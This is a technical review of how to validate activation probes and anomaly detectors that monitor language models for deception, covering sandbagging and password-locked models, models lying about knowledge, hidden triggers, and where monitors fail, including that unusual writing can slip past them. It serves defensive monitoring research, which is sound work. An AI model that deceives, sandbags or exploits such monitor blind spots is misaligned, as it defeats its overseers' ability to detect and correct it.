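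The choice of validation set can determine whether a method appears to work. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label in the calibration domains but is misleading in the test domain. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains from specialised methods on this task disappear when researchers choose settings without using the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the gap between oracle and ordinary selection to measure possible leakage. It recommends testing on several domains at once, since a single setting is less likely to fit all of them by chance.

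Using only the calibration domains is fair, but it doesn't ensure a good choice. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tested selection rules that account for how the calibration domains differ, including one rule fixed in advance and then applied to two new image collections. The rules were plausible but gave no reliable gains on unseen targets. One possible reason is that the calibration domains differ from each other in other ways than they differ from a new domain.

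The paper also distinguishes choosing a setting from choosing the rule that selects it. Suppose a developer tries two rules, one based on average performance across families and one based on performance on the worst family. If they keep whichever rule does better on sandbagging, they have used the sandbagging labels to choose it. The developer therefore has to fix the rule before looking at the final family.

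The case for rotating families is therefore stronger for estimating error than for choosing settings. Rotation helped with both on the oat harvests, but that is one data set. Another option, described in *An Empirical Framework*, is to reserve a whole domain for choosing settings, preferably one between the calibration and target domains. If the target domain is agents that hide a task of their own accord, the reserved domain might be agents instructed to hide one.

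### Does validation need a second data set?

All of these schemes reuse a single collection of cases. In *Principles of Proper Validation*, Esbensen and Geladi (2010) argue that only a separate test set gives valid results. They say cross-validation simulates such a test poorly because it omits the variation that comes from sampling again. Some sampling errors produce a bias that changes from one collection to the next, which they argue no statistical correction can remove. They would abolish cross-validation or, failing that, require analysts to state what it leaves out.

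For a deception probe, a second data set of this kind would need different people to write the scenarios and perhaps a different model to generate the text. The new data might then lack patterns that run through the first set, such as slightly vaguer wording in the false answers. Rotating which families are held out would not reveal such a pattern, because every family would share it.

Westad and Marini agree that a representative, independent test set of sufficient size is the most conservative check. But they warn that a test set that is too small or too uniform may give a worse estimate than cross-validation, and their rule of thumb is to cross-validate when there are fewer than 40 samples. They also point out that even with a test set, the analyst has to choose the number of components on the calibration cases, and should do so by cross-validating across whole groups.

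Harrell (2017), in *Split-Sample Model Validation*, objects to a single random split because a different one could give quite different results. He considers splitting unstable below about 20,000 subjects and prefers resampling. However, he is objecting to dividing one data set in two, which Esbensen and Geladi would presumably also reject because both halves come from the same round of sampling.

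For deception probes, the main constraint is the number of groups, which here are scenario families. Collecting 5,000 new responses from a single family cannot show how much results vary between families. A developer with enough resources should first rotate which existing families are held out, to choose settings and measure that variation, and then collect a new set covering several families and use it once.

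### From a ranking to an alarm

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a ranking. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them at a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 95 correct alarms and about 9,999 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

A threshold can also fail on new cases even when the scores still rank them well, as happened with the false denials of knowledge. Suppose the validation scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for honest answers and 3 for deceptive ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the honest answers. The table shows how that threshold performs if every score in the target set is one unit higher or lower.

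| Shift in all scores | AUROC | Honest answers flagged | Deceptive answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| One unit up | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| One unit down | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

Among the million responses, the upward shift would raise false alarms from about 10,000 to 92,000. A new system prompt or a longer conversation might be enough to cause this shift.

If only one response in 10,000 is deceptive, the developer can use a large sample of unlabelled target responses to set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them. Nearly all the responses are honest, so the false-positive rate will also be close to 1%. This method fails if lies are more common than the developer believes, and the developer has to repeat it when the traffic changes. It also doesn't measure how many lies the probe will catch.

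A validation set without any errors still leaves room for a substantial error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support a false-positive rate below 0.0095%, a developer would therefore need about 32,000 independent honest responses with no false alarms. Collecting that many is feasible for a widely used model, provided the responses are honest. Lies are much harder to collect, and a probe that catches all 50 lies in an independent sample may still miss up to 6% of similar lies.

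The cases have to be independent, and 50 lies from one scenario may provide little more evidence than one lie. To measure how often the probe fails on whole families of lies, we have to count families, so n is the number of families. A probe that succeeds on all six could still fail on as many as 39% of families (the 95% upper bound from the exact formula, since 3/n is too rough for so small a number). This bound also assumes that someone drew the six families at random from all the kinds of lie that matter, which nobody can do.

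### What makes a response deceptive?

Every estimate so far relies on the reference values being correct. Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Neither a false answer nor one that contradicts the model's other statements is enough to establish strategic deception.

An example of lying requires that the model believed its statement was false when it made it. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was so hard to persuade otherwise that they think the prompt had changed its beliefs about itself. If so, its false statements about its identity were sincere. Wang and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, whether or not it means to deceive. They looked for evidence that the model knew the truth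 in each of their five settings, and the strength of that evidence varies.

- In one setting, Claude answered multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seemed likely to misuse the answer. Asked neutrally, it got each of these questions right at least 75% of the time.
- In another, a model followed instructions written in a cipher and then denied knowing what they were. It could not have followed them without the knowledge it denied, so this is about as strong as such evidence gets.
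- A third model had learned to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When the researchers had it continue the conversation, it admitted an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones. This is much weaker evidence that it knew which solutions were wrong.

The model must also have taken the situation as real. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent being questioned by the president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its posture and gaze, then assured the president that everything was secure. MASK would label this dishonest, although it may be no more deceptive than playing a flat-earther at a user's request. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

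Finally, the false statement should depend on what the listener would come to believe. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it goes on whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to affect what Alice believes either. To find out, researchers have to vary the circumstances. For example, if a model has traded on inside information, they could tell it that its manager already has the records and see whether it still denies the trade.

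A model's written reasoning can make deception easy to label, since some models state outright that they intend to deceive. But if researchers rely only on these statements, they will label every unstated deception as honest. They then cannot use the validation set to tell whether a probe detects deception or only text about deceiving. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents, whose actions can contradict what they say, though a simple learned habit may explain that behaviour too.

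Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two probes. Suppose a validation set contains 100 "lies", of which 60 are role-play and 40 are real attempts to mislead, which are what the developer wants to detect. A perfect detector of real attempts flags 40 and appears to miss the other 60. A probe that detects only role-play flags 60, so the developer would prefer it even though it misses every real attempt.

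### When instructed lies stand in for real ones

Suppose a probe catches all 300 independent instructed lies from a family not used to build it. By the 3/n rule, it probably misses fewer than 1% of lies of that kind. This bound does not cover unprompted lies, because the sample contained none, and adding more instructed lies would only tighten the bound for instructed lies. The probe may still work on unprompted deception, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether it does, and that developers need such evidence before they take a disruptive step like halting a deployment because of an alarm.

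Poor results on stand-ins, such as instructed lies, are also ambiguous. They are a reason to doubt a probe, but they don't prove it useless. A probe that detects strategic deception perfectly might miss a false answer that is only a trained reflex, because the two may have nothing in common inside the model.

A developer can still arrange the stand-ins by how closely they resemble the feared case. Instructed lies might come first, then models trained to conceal a goal, and then agents that deny doing something they were never told to do or hide. If the probe catches fewer lies at each step, the developer has little reason to expect it to do better on the feared case. The most realistic cases will be the scarcest. They might improve the probe if added to the calibration set, but a few dozen are usually more useful in the final validation set. Even if the probe caught all of 20 such cases,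 its miss rate could still be 14%.

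## How can one tell that a new case lies outside the calibration?

A regression gives a prediction for any activation, even one unlike anything in the calibration set. Validation measures the regression's accuracy only on the kinds of case tested, so the user has to judge whether each new case is of one of those kinds. Chemists judge this from two numbers, Hotelling's T² and the Q residual, which they compute for every new spectrum along with the prediction.

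T² compares a case's scores with their usual spread:

$$T^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{t_j^2}{s_j^2}$$

Here t_j is the case's score on component j, and s_j² is the variance of that score in the calibration set. A high T² means that the case has an unusual amount of a familiar kind of variation. Q is the squared length of whatever the components leave unexplained:

$$Q = \lVert (x - \bar{x}) - P\,t \rVert^2$$

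The columns of P are the loadings, so Pt is the part of the activation that the components reproduce. A high Q means the case varies in a way the components do not cover.

Suppose activations have three coordinates: topic, deception and language. In the calibration set, their variances are 16, 1 and 0.01. Language varies so little because nearly every answer is in English. A two-component PCR keeps topic and deception.

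| New case | Activation | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medical answer | (4, 1, 0.1) | 2 | 0.01 |
| Answer full of medical jargon | (16, 1, 0.1) | 17 | 0.01 |
| Medical answer in Swahili | (4, 1, 3) | 2 | 9 |

The jargon magnifies any mistake in the weights. If the topic weight is wrong by 0.05, the prediction is off by 0.2 for the ordinary answer and by 0.8 for the one full of jargon. The Swahili answer gets the same prediction as the ordinary one because the regression ignores the language coordinate. That prediction may well be right, but the calibration set provides almost no evidence either way.

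If the scores are normally distributed and the calibration set is large, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. With two components, 95% of ordinary cases fall below 5.99. With only 20 calibration cases, the variances are less certain and the limit rises to about 7.9. Limits for Q depend on how much the omitted components vary. Chemists have approximate formulas, but the simplest choice is the 95th percentile of Q among validation cases. The calibration cases would give far too low a limit when coordinates outnumber cases. For example, if 32 calibration cases have 4,096 coordinates of independent noise with variance 1, then 31 components reproduce every case exactly, so each has a Q of 0, while a new case of the same kind has a Q of about 4,200.

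If the analyst keeps every component, T² becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance, a common anomaly score for language-model activations. If there are few calibration cases, directions that hardly varied among them can then dominate the score, so researchers often add a constant to all the variances, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) does. But according to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), inputs that cause misbehaviour stand out most in dimensions that normally vary little. T² on a few leading components misses changes in those dimensions. Q includes the changes but doesn't divide them by each dimension's usual variance, so larger ordinary variation in other dimensions can hide them.

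### Prediction intervals from past errors

T² and Q measure how unusual a case is, but not how large its prediction error may be. Conformal prediction estimates the size of this error from errors on earlier cases. With 99 validation cases, the procedure for a 95% interval is as follows.

1. Fit the regression to the calibration set.
2. Predict the validation cases and record the size of each error.
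3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest, q.
4. Give each new prediction ŷ the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the validation cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than q. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or the regression is poor, though a poor regression will give wide intervals.

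*Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* applies this procedure to PCR and PLS and adds a version in which the interval's width varies from case to case. This version divides the range of each component's scores into bins and finds the 95th percentile of the errors in each bin. A new case falls into one bin per component, and the average of those bins' percentiles, weighted by each component's share of the variance in X, determines the width of its interval. The width can therefore vary with the local error, but this version lacks the exact guarantee.

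The paper tested both versions on a satellite image with a simulated property whose noise grew along the first principal component. The variable intervals contained the true value for 95.2% of the test cases, and the fixed intervals for 90.2%. The fixed intervals may have fallen short because the cases for fitting, validation and testing came from three separate regions of the image, so they were not exchangeable. This is more likely than the paper's explanation, that a fixed width cannot adapt to uneven noise, because uneven noise alone would not break the guarantee, which concerns average coverage.

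On the corn spectra, the variable intervals around PLS predictions of moisture contained every test value, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. In two harder examples, soil moisture and a leaf trait, the paper identified the best settings from their coverage on the test set, so coverage looks closer to 95% than it would on new data. For soil moisture with eight bins, the share of test values outside the interval ranged from 4.8% to 13.7%, depending on the number of components.

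The variable intervals also don't widen beyond the calibration range. If a score lies beyond the last bin, the method uses that bin's errors, so a case far outside the calibration set can get the same interval as one at its edge. The weighting is also a problem for activations. In the four balanced cases from the PCR example, topic would get 94% of the weight, so the interval width would mostly reflect how errors vary with topic.

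For a yes/no property coded as 1 and −1, an interval from −1.2 to 1.8 contains both codes, so the prediction is consistent with either answer. An interval from 1.5 to 4.5 contains neither, which suggests that the case is unusual. The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 1% of responses are deceptive, the intervals could miss the true value for every deceptive response and still contain it 99% of the time overall. Computing q separately for deceptive responses would fix this, but it requires enough labelled examples of the kind of deception that will occur in use.

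Tibshirani and colleagues relaxed the exchangeability requirement in 2019 with weighted conformal prediction. The method weights each validation error by the ratio of target to calibration density, as reweighted PLS would weight the case. It also has the same requirements as reweighted PLS: a good estimate of the ratio, an unchanged rule, and a calibration population that includes every kind of target case. The new case gets a weight too, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If 99 validation cases have a weight of 1 each and the new case has a weight of 6, the new case has 5.7% of the total weight. A 95% interval can leave out only 5% of the weight, so it has to be infinite because the validation set has too few cases of that kind to limit the error.

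### Which anomalies do detectors find?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tests whether distances between activations reveal that a model has started to behave differently. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one list and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. They fitted detectors to activations from easy questions with names from the first list, then tested whether the detectors could tell the two kinds of prompt apart on hard questions with names not used in fitting.

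The test comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), where the detector used the outputs of probes at every layer to compute a Mahalanobis distance. That version used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. The average AUROC was 0.95, according to EleutherAI, and performance fell significantly when the names were more varied.

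The table gives AUROCs for three of Johnston and colleagues' tasks. The averages cover many detectors. The best scores are optimistic because the researchers picked them using the test labels.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

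Over all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks, but close to chance or below on the other five. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to behave differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. Llama had learned to behave differently on the sentiment task, but the detectors mostly missed the difference.

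Changing the detector's formula made little difference. The performance of the Mahalanobis detector and a nearest-neighbour detector had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. Access to unlabelled test cases helped more, raising the best average on Mistral to 0.936. Even successful detectors did not specifically identify wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule gave the right answer and 0.790 where it gave a wrong one. The detector was probably responding to the name or to the way the model worked out its answer.

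### How often does harmless novelty set them off?

In the population task, EleutherAI found that hard questions had different activations from easy ones even when the model answered normally. A distance-based detector cannot distinguish this harmless difference from a harmful one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, measured the problem in a filter meant to reject requests that a chatbot does not support. They used the conformal method on held-out familiar cases to set each limit so that about 5% of such cases would exceed it. The table shows the share of new cases flagged by the Mahalanobis distance and by a score similar to Q, which measures whether a case leaves the space of the leading principal components.

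| Familiar cases | New cases | Mahalanobis | Q-like score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 5% | 5% |
| Film reviews | Translation texts | 100% | 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 92% | 89% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic task | 0% | 0% |
| Supported banking requests | Unsupported banking requests | 18% | 12% |
| Supported banking requests | The same kinds of request, reworded | 100% | 89% |

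Both detectors flagged nearly all the reworded requests, which the chatbot should have accepted, but few of the unsupported requests. A language model had reworded the requests, so the detectors may have been responding to its style. Both scores were usually higher for the sentence pairs than for newsgroup posts, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.81, but almost none of the pairs exceeded the limit.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether anomaly detection helps a safety classifier catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They trained the classifier on ordinary harmful and harmless conversations and tested it on seven kinds of failure kept out of the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar conversations, it caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance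 of its own activations raised the average to 44.8%.

The improvement was uneven. Detection of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. Detection of conversations in which the assistant hid its use of tools rose only from 2.8% to 8.5%, and detection of insecure code from 0% to 1.8%. Feng and colleagues also plotted the leading principal components of a larger classifier's activations. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and the distance helped least with failures along the same line, such as extreme flattery. They suggest that a network may represent different inputs alike if the difference did not matter in its training.

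The combined monitor wrongly flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. A detector for hidden triggers in *Watch the Weights* (2025) had a similar problem. It measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's activations, with a limit based on 5,000 ordinary chats. Harmful requests without a trigger exceeded the limit much more often than ordinary chats did, and some showed larger shifts than requests with a trigger.

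In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report much better results, including false-positive rates up to 40 times lower than those of specialised safety classifiers and stable performance in more than 14 languages. But the safe prompts in their main benchmarks came from the same collection they used to fit the detector, so those rates are little evidence of how often it would flag harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind. They do, however, report 75% fewer wrongly refused prompts on a benchmark for excessive refusals. Their detector uses numerical summaries of the text from separate encoders, so it cannot reveal anything about the monitored model that isn't in the text.

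A more elaborate residual might reduce false alarms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then scores new prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. This score resembles Q, but uses a whole network instead of the components. The reference model can learn ordinary effects of further training that a few components would miss, but harmless text unlike its training data could still produce a large difference.

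### When the activations look ordinary

Two cases with the same activation have the same T², Q, prediction and conformal interval, even if their reference values differ. These numbers therefore can't be used to detect a change in the relation between activations and the property. Suppose activation (4, 1) went with deception throughout the calibration set, but after further training the model produces the same activation when it honestly describes someone else's lie. T² and Q would look normal, and the regression would wrongly predict deception.

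A prediction can also be wrong for an ordinary-looking case even when the rule has not changed. In the earlier eight-case example, one-component PLS gives the wrong sign for the honest medical answer. That answer's T² is 0.67, lower than the 1.11 of the deceptive medical answers. Its Q is 2.74, higher than their 0.18, but a quarter of the calibration cases have a Q that high, so a limit set to accept 95% of calibration cases would accept it too.

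If the target set contains only these exceptional cases, their average Q is 2.74, compared with 0.82 in the calibration set. A stream of cases can therefore look unusual even when each case could have come from the calibration set. Li and colleagues describe a running test for this. With their settings and a 5% limit, a total starts at 1 and is multiplied by 6 for each case flagged as over the limit and by about 0.74 for each other case. As long as each case has at most a 5% chance of being flagged, whatever came before it, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If 18% of cases are flagged, the total should reach 100 after roughly 65 cases. On the unsupported banking requests, where the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 18%, the test raised an alarm in 76% of the streams. But it also raised an alarm in every stream of reworded requests, and it cannot detect a change in the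 relation between the activations and the hidden property if the activations themselves stay the same.

### What to do with a flagged case

The simplest option is to abstain from predicting. A limit that passes 95% of familiar cases would still cause 50,000 abstentions in a million ordinary responses, and using T² and Q together could double that. If the flagged responses go through unchecked, anyone can avoid the monitor by writing in an unusual way. If the system blocks them, a detector like the one in the Swahili test would shut out nearly all Swahili speakers. Abstention works best when flagged cases are rare and another check is available, such as a human reviewer.

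Obtaining a label takes more work, but it is the only option that shows whether the prediction was right. Some unflagged cases should be labelled too, chosen at random, because the relation between the activations and the property can change while the activations still look ordinary. If the prediction is wrong for one unflagged case in 20, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. For deception, the reviewer also needs a way to establish the truth; otherwise the label may be no more accurate than the prediction.

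Recalibration is worthwhile when the same kind of new case keeps appearing. If these cases have a high Q, the calibration data should include examples of the new kind; if they have a high T², it should include more cases at the extremes of a familiar kind. A few added examples may be enough to stop the false alarms. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used for the Mahalanobis distance, the share of harmless Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many of the unfamiliar failures as before.

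But this changed only what the detector treats as familiar, not the safety classifier. The Swahili test set contained only harmless conversations, so it can't show whether the monitor would catch harmful ones. A developer who updates the detector this way should also test the regression on labelled cases of the new kind, both honest and deceptive, and refit it if it predicts them poorly.

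## What changes when the new case is another model?

A calibration fitted on one spectrometer often gives biased predictions on a second, because the lamps, detectors and wavelength scales differ slightly and the same flour produces two different spectra. Repeating the protein analysis for each instrument would be expensive, so chemists convert the second instrument's readings into those the first would have given. They call this calibration transfer, and one common method is direct standardisation.

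1. Record the spectra of the same few samples on both instruments. The samples need no reference values.
2. Put the spectra in two matrices, with the samples in the same order, and centre both.
3. Find the matrix F that best converts one into the other:

$$X_{\text{new}}\,F \approx X_{\text{old}}.$$

4. Multiply each later spectrum from the new instrument by F, then apply the old regression.

With 950 wavelengths, F contains 902,500 numbers, far more than a few dozen samples can determine. Piecewise direct standardisation predicts each old reading from a narrow window of wavelengths on the new instrument. A five-wavelength window leaves fewer than 5,000 numbers to estimate. This works because a reading at 2,055 nanometres on one instrument corresponds to a reading taken very close to 2,055 nanometres on the other.

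The coordinates of two independently trained language models do not correspond in this way. Suppose one model's activations are (topic, deception) and another's are (deception, topic). The weights (0, 1) would detect deception in the first model and topic in the second. Direct standardisation could learn the swap from texts run through both models. It would need thousands of texts for models with 4,096 coordinates, but unlabelled text is easy to get. The piecewise version would not help, because neighbouring coordinates in a network have no particular relation to each other.

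A more basic difficulty is that the property itself may change from one model to another. The same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another, so texts shared between models cannot serve as common examples of an intention to deceive. This problem does not arise with the protein content of flour, which is the same in either spectrometer, or with the falsity of a statement, which is the same whichever model reads it.

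### Describing a case by its distance to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a conversion matrix. They pick a few hundred examples from the calibration set as anchors and run them through every model. For each new case, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector u and compute its angle to the corresponding vector v of each anchor:

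$$s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

With 300 anchors, every case becomes a list of 300 angles, however wide or deep the model is. The 17th angle is always measured to the 17th anchor, so a probe fitted to one model's angles can be applied to another's.

Suppose the anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new case has (4, 1). Its angles to the two anchors are 14° and 76°. These angles stay the same if a second model swaps the two coordinates of every activation, rotates every activation by the same angle, or multiplies all coordinates by the same number. But if the second model doubles only the first coordinate, the case becomes (8, 1) and the angles become 7° and 83°. The method therefore requires the two models to arrange the examples in roughly the same shape.

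Bakker and Louizos used linear probes, not PLS, although PLS was designed for data like these 300 overlapping angles. In one group of tests, six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, and the probes predicted the correct option from the activation just before the answer. In another, probes used the first 128 tokens of a mathematics solution to predict whether it would be correct. The table shows AUROCs, with the last column giving the result when the researchers chose the source model by testing its probe on the other source models.

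| Property | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, other models | Anchored probe, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Solution will be correct, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

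As a check, the researchers also moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. Those probes did no better than chance.

The multiple-choice results are less impressive than they look, because the correct option is usually the one the model is about to choose. The six models averaged 96% correct on SciQ, 87% on MMLU and 69% on TruthfulQA. Probes for the model's own choice transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.983 when the source was chosen in advance. A transferred probe that detected only the model's choice would do well on SciQ and MMLU and much worse on TruthfulQA, which is the pattern in the table.

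Most of the drop in performance on TruthfulQA came from Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that dataset. Every probe from another model scored near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, while a probe fitted to its own activations still did well, so those activations contained information about the correct answer that the transferred probes did not pick up. This is discouraging for lie detection, which aims to find an answer that the model does not give.

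The mathematics probes are better evidence, since the model's next token doesn't show whether an unfinished solution is correct. With a chosen source model, they did as well as ordinary probes fitted to the target model. But on GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the original group, the transferred probe scored 0.524, while a probe fitted to that model scored about 0.785. GPT-OSS was also the only model in that comparison to send each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which may have contributed to the failure.

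Results for unsafe responses fell between these extremes. A probe from a chosen source had an AUROC of 0.864 on one collection of prompts and 0.836 on another, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes fitted to the target model. On Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS, the AUROCs ranged from 0.575 to 0.726. Some of those figures are very uncertain because the newer models produced few unsafe responses. Performance also dropped more at a false-positive rate of 10% than it did in AUROC.

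Changing the data as well as the model made some transfers worse. Probes calibrated on MATH and moved to another model scored 0.705 on GSM8K, which has easier problems. This was better than the 0.630 scored by ordinary probes that stayed on the same model. When both the data and the model changed, probes for unsafe responses scored 0.651 in one direction and 0.796 in the other. The new cases lay farther from the anchors in the harder direction, so a developer could use the distance to the nearest anchor as a rough warning of poor transfer.

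Testing a probe on the source models did not show that it would fail on GPT-OSS, but testing it on a small labelled sample from GPT-OSS would have. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the difference between 0.52 and 0.78 would be easy to detect. None of these experiments tested deception.

### How long does a probe last when its model is updated?

A fine-tuned model differs less from the original than a different model would, and the coordinates of the two versions still roughly correspond. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether this is enough to keep a probe working. Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell whether an alarming-looking request was unsafe. Duan then kept the probes fixed while the models changed.

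Some updates only quantized the model (stored its weights with fewer digits to save memory), and these rarely lowered AUROC much. It fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 combinations of model, property, update, layer and repeated fit, and never fell below 0.70. Messenger likewise found that quantization changed the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in one Llama model by at most 4.4%.

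Fine-tuning did much more damage. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and in 54% when LoRA started from a quantized model. About one probe in seven dropped below 0.70. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of all combinations, including those with quantization, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from ones that only looked unsafe.

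These percentages are less precise than they look. The 1,680 fine-tuning combinations come from only four sets of trained weights for each of two models. The count is that high because it covers four properties, six layers and five refits, and because three of each model's four sets were tested in two almost equivalent forms. Another round of fine-tuning on other data could give quite different rates.

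The information had mostly survived the updates. In 42 cases, Duan refitted the probe to the new activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A repair without labels worked about as well. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the unchanged probe to the result. This method, which is essentially direct standardisation, repaired all 111 cases that needed it, under a lenient criterion of recovering half of the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. For personal information, the repaired probes scored about 0.86, the same as before the update. As expected, fitting the map on deliberately mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

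Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals and found that their anchored probes held up better than ordinary ones. This is expected, because angles do not change when fine-tuning rotates all the activations together.

However, a label-free repair may be dangerous when the property describes the model's behaviour. Duan's properties all describe the prompt, and a prompt that contains a phone number still contains it after fine-tuning. Suppose instead that the old model answered a medical question honestly, with activation (4, −1), and the fine-tuned model answers it deceptively, with activation (4, 1). If the developer fits the map on such questions, the map will convert (4, 1) into (4, −1), and the old probe will classify the deceptive answer as honest. A chemist would make the same mistake by standardising two instruments with a sample that had spoiled between the measurements.

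A developer can reduce this risk by fitting the map only on texts whose relevant property cannot have changed, such as scripted statements placed in the model's context. But a map fitted this way may not work well on the model's own responses, so the developer still needs to test the repaired probe on labelled responses from the updated model.

### One row for each model

When the property belongs to the whole model, such as whether somebody has removed its safety training, the calibration set has only one example per model.

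Messenger's tool, the Activation-based Model Scanner, scores each model by the separation between harmful and harmless prompts described earlier. When each model was held out in turn, the tool classified 10 of 14 correctly. If the 14 were an independent random sample, the 95% interval for the accuracy would be 42% to 92%. Half were ordinary instruction-tuned models, so answering "intact" every time would get seven right. Guessing with a 50% chance of being right on each model would get ten or more right about 9% of the time.

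The scores are also uncertain. Messenger resampled the 16 pairs of prompts 1,000 times to see how much each score depended on them. Over 14 models and three safety-related concepts, the median 95% interval was 3.36 units wide, while the threshold for intact training was 3.5. The interval contained that threshold in 26 of the 42 cases. One model scored 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The score is biased upwards because the same prompts are used to find the line and to measure the separation along it, much as a PLS regression fits its own calibration cases too well.

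More prompts would narrow these intervals but would not settle where the threshold belongs. Suppose a developer estimates the average score of intact models from M models, using n prompts for each. If true scores vary between models with variance σ_M², and individual prompts add noise with variance σ_P², the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Mn}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as the developer adds prompts. Let σ_M² be 4 and σ_P² be 16.

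| Models | Prompts per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 10,000 | 0.53 |
| 140 | 16 | 0.19 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 16 to 10,000 barely reduces the error, while using ten times as many models cuts it by two-thirds. In Messenger's data, the threshold for intact training ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which single model was left out. His intervals omit this source of error because he resampled prompts and kept the models fixed.

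The 14 models are also related to each other. Nine belong to the Llama family, and five of those are versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, the official assistant and three modifications. When one of the five is left out, the other four help to set its threshold. To estimate performance on an unfamiliar base model, Messenger would have to leave out each model's relatives along with it. Leaving out whole families would give only four tests, and two of the families have a single member. Even a scanner that succeeded on all four could fail on up to 53% of families, by the exact formula that gave 39% for six.

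Modifications with the same name can also have different effects. Two of the models had undergone abliteration, an edit that removes the direction associated with refusing requests. The score fell from 5.67 to 3.33 in the Llama version but only from 4.66 to 4.54 in the Gemma version, although the Gemma version complied with every harmful request in the behavioural test. According to Messenger, the maker of the Gemma version had used a different procedure because the standard one did not work properly on Gemma.

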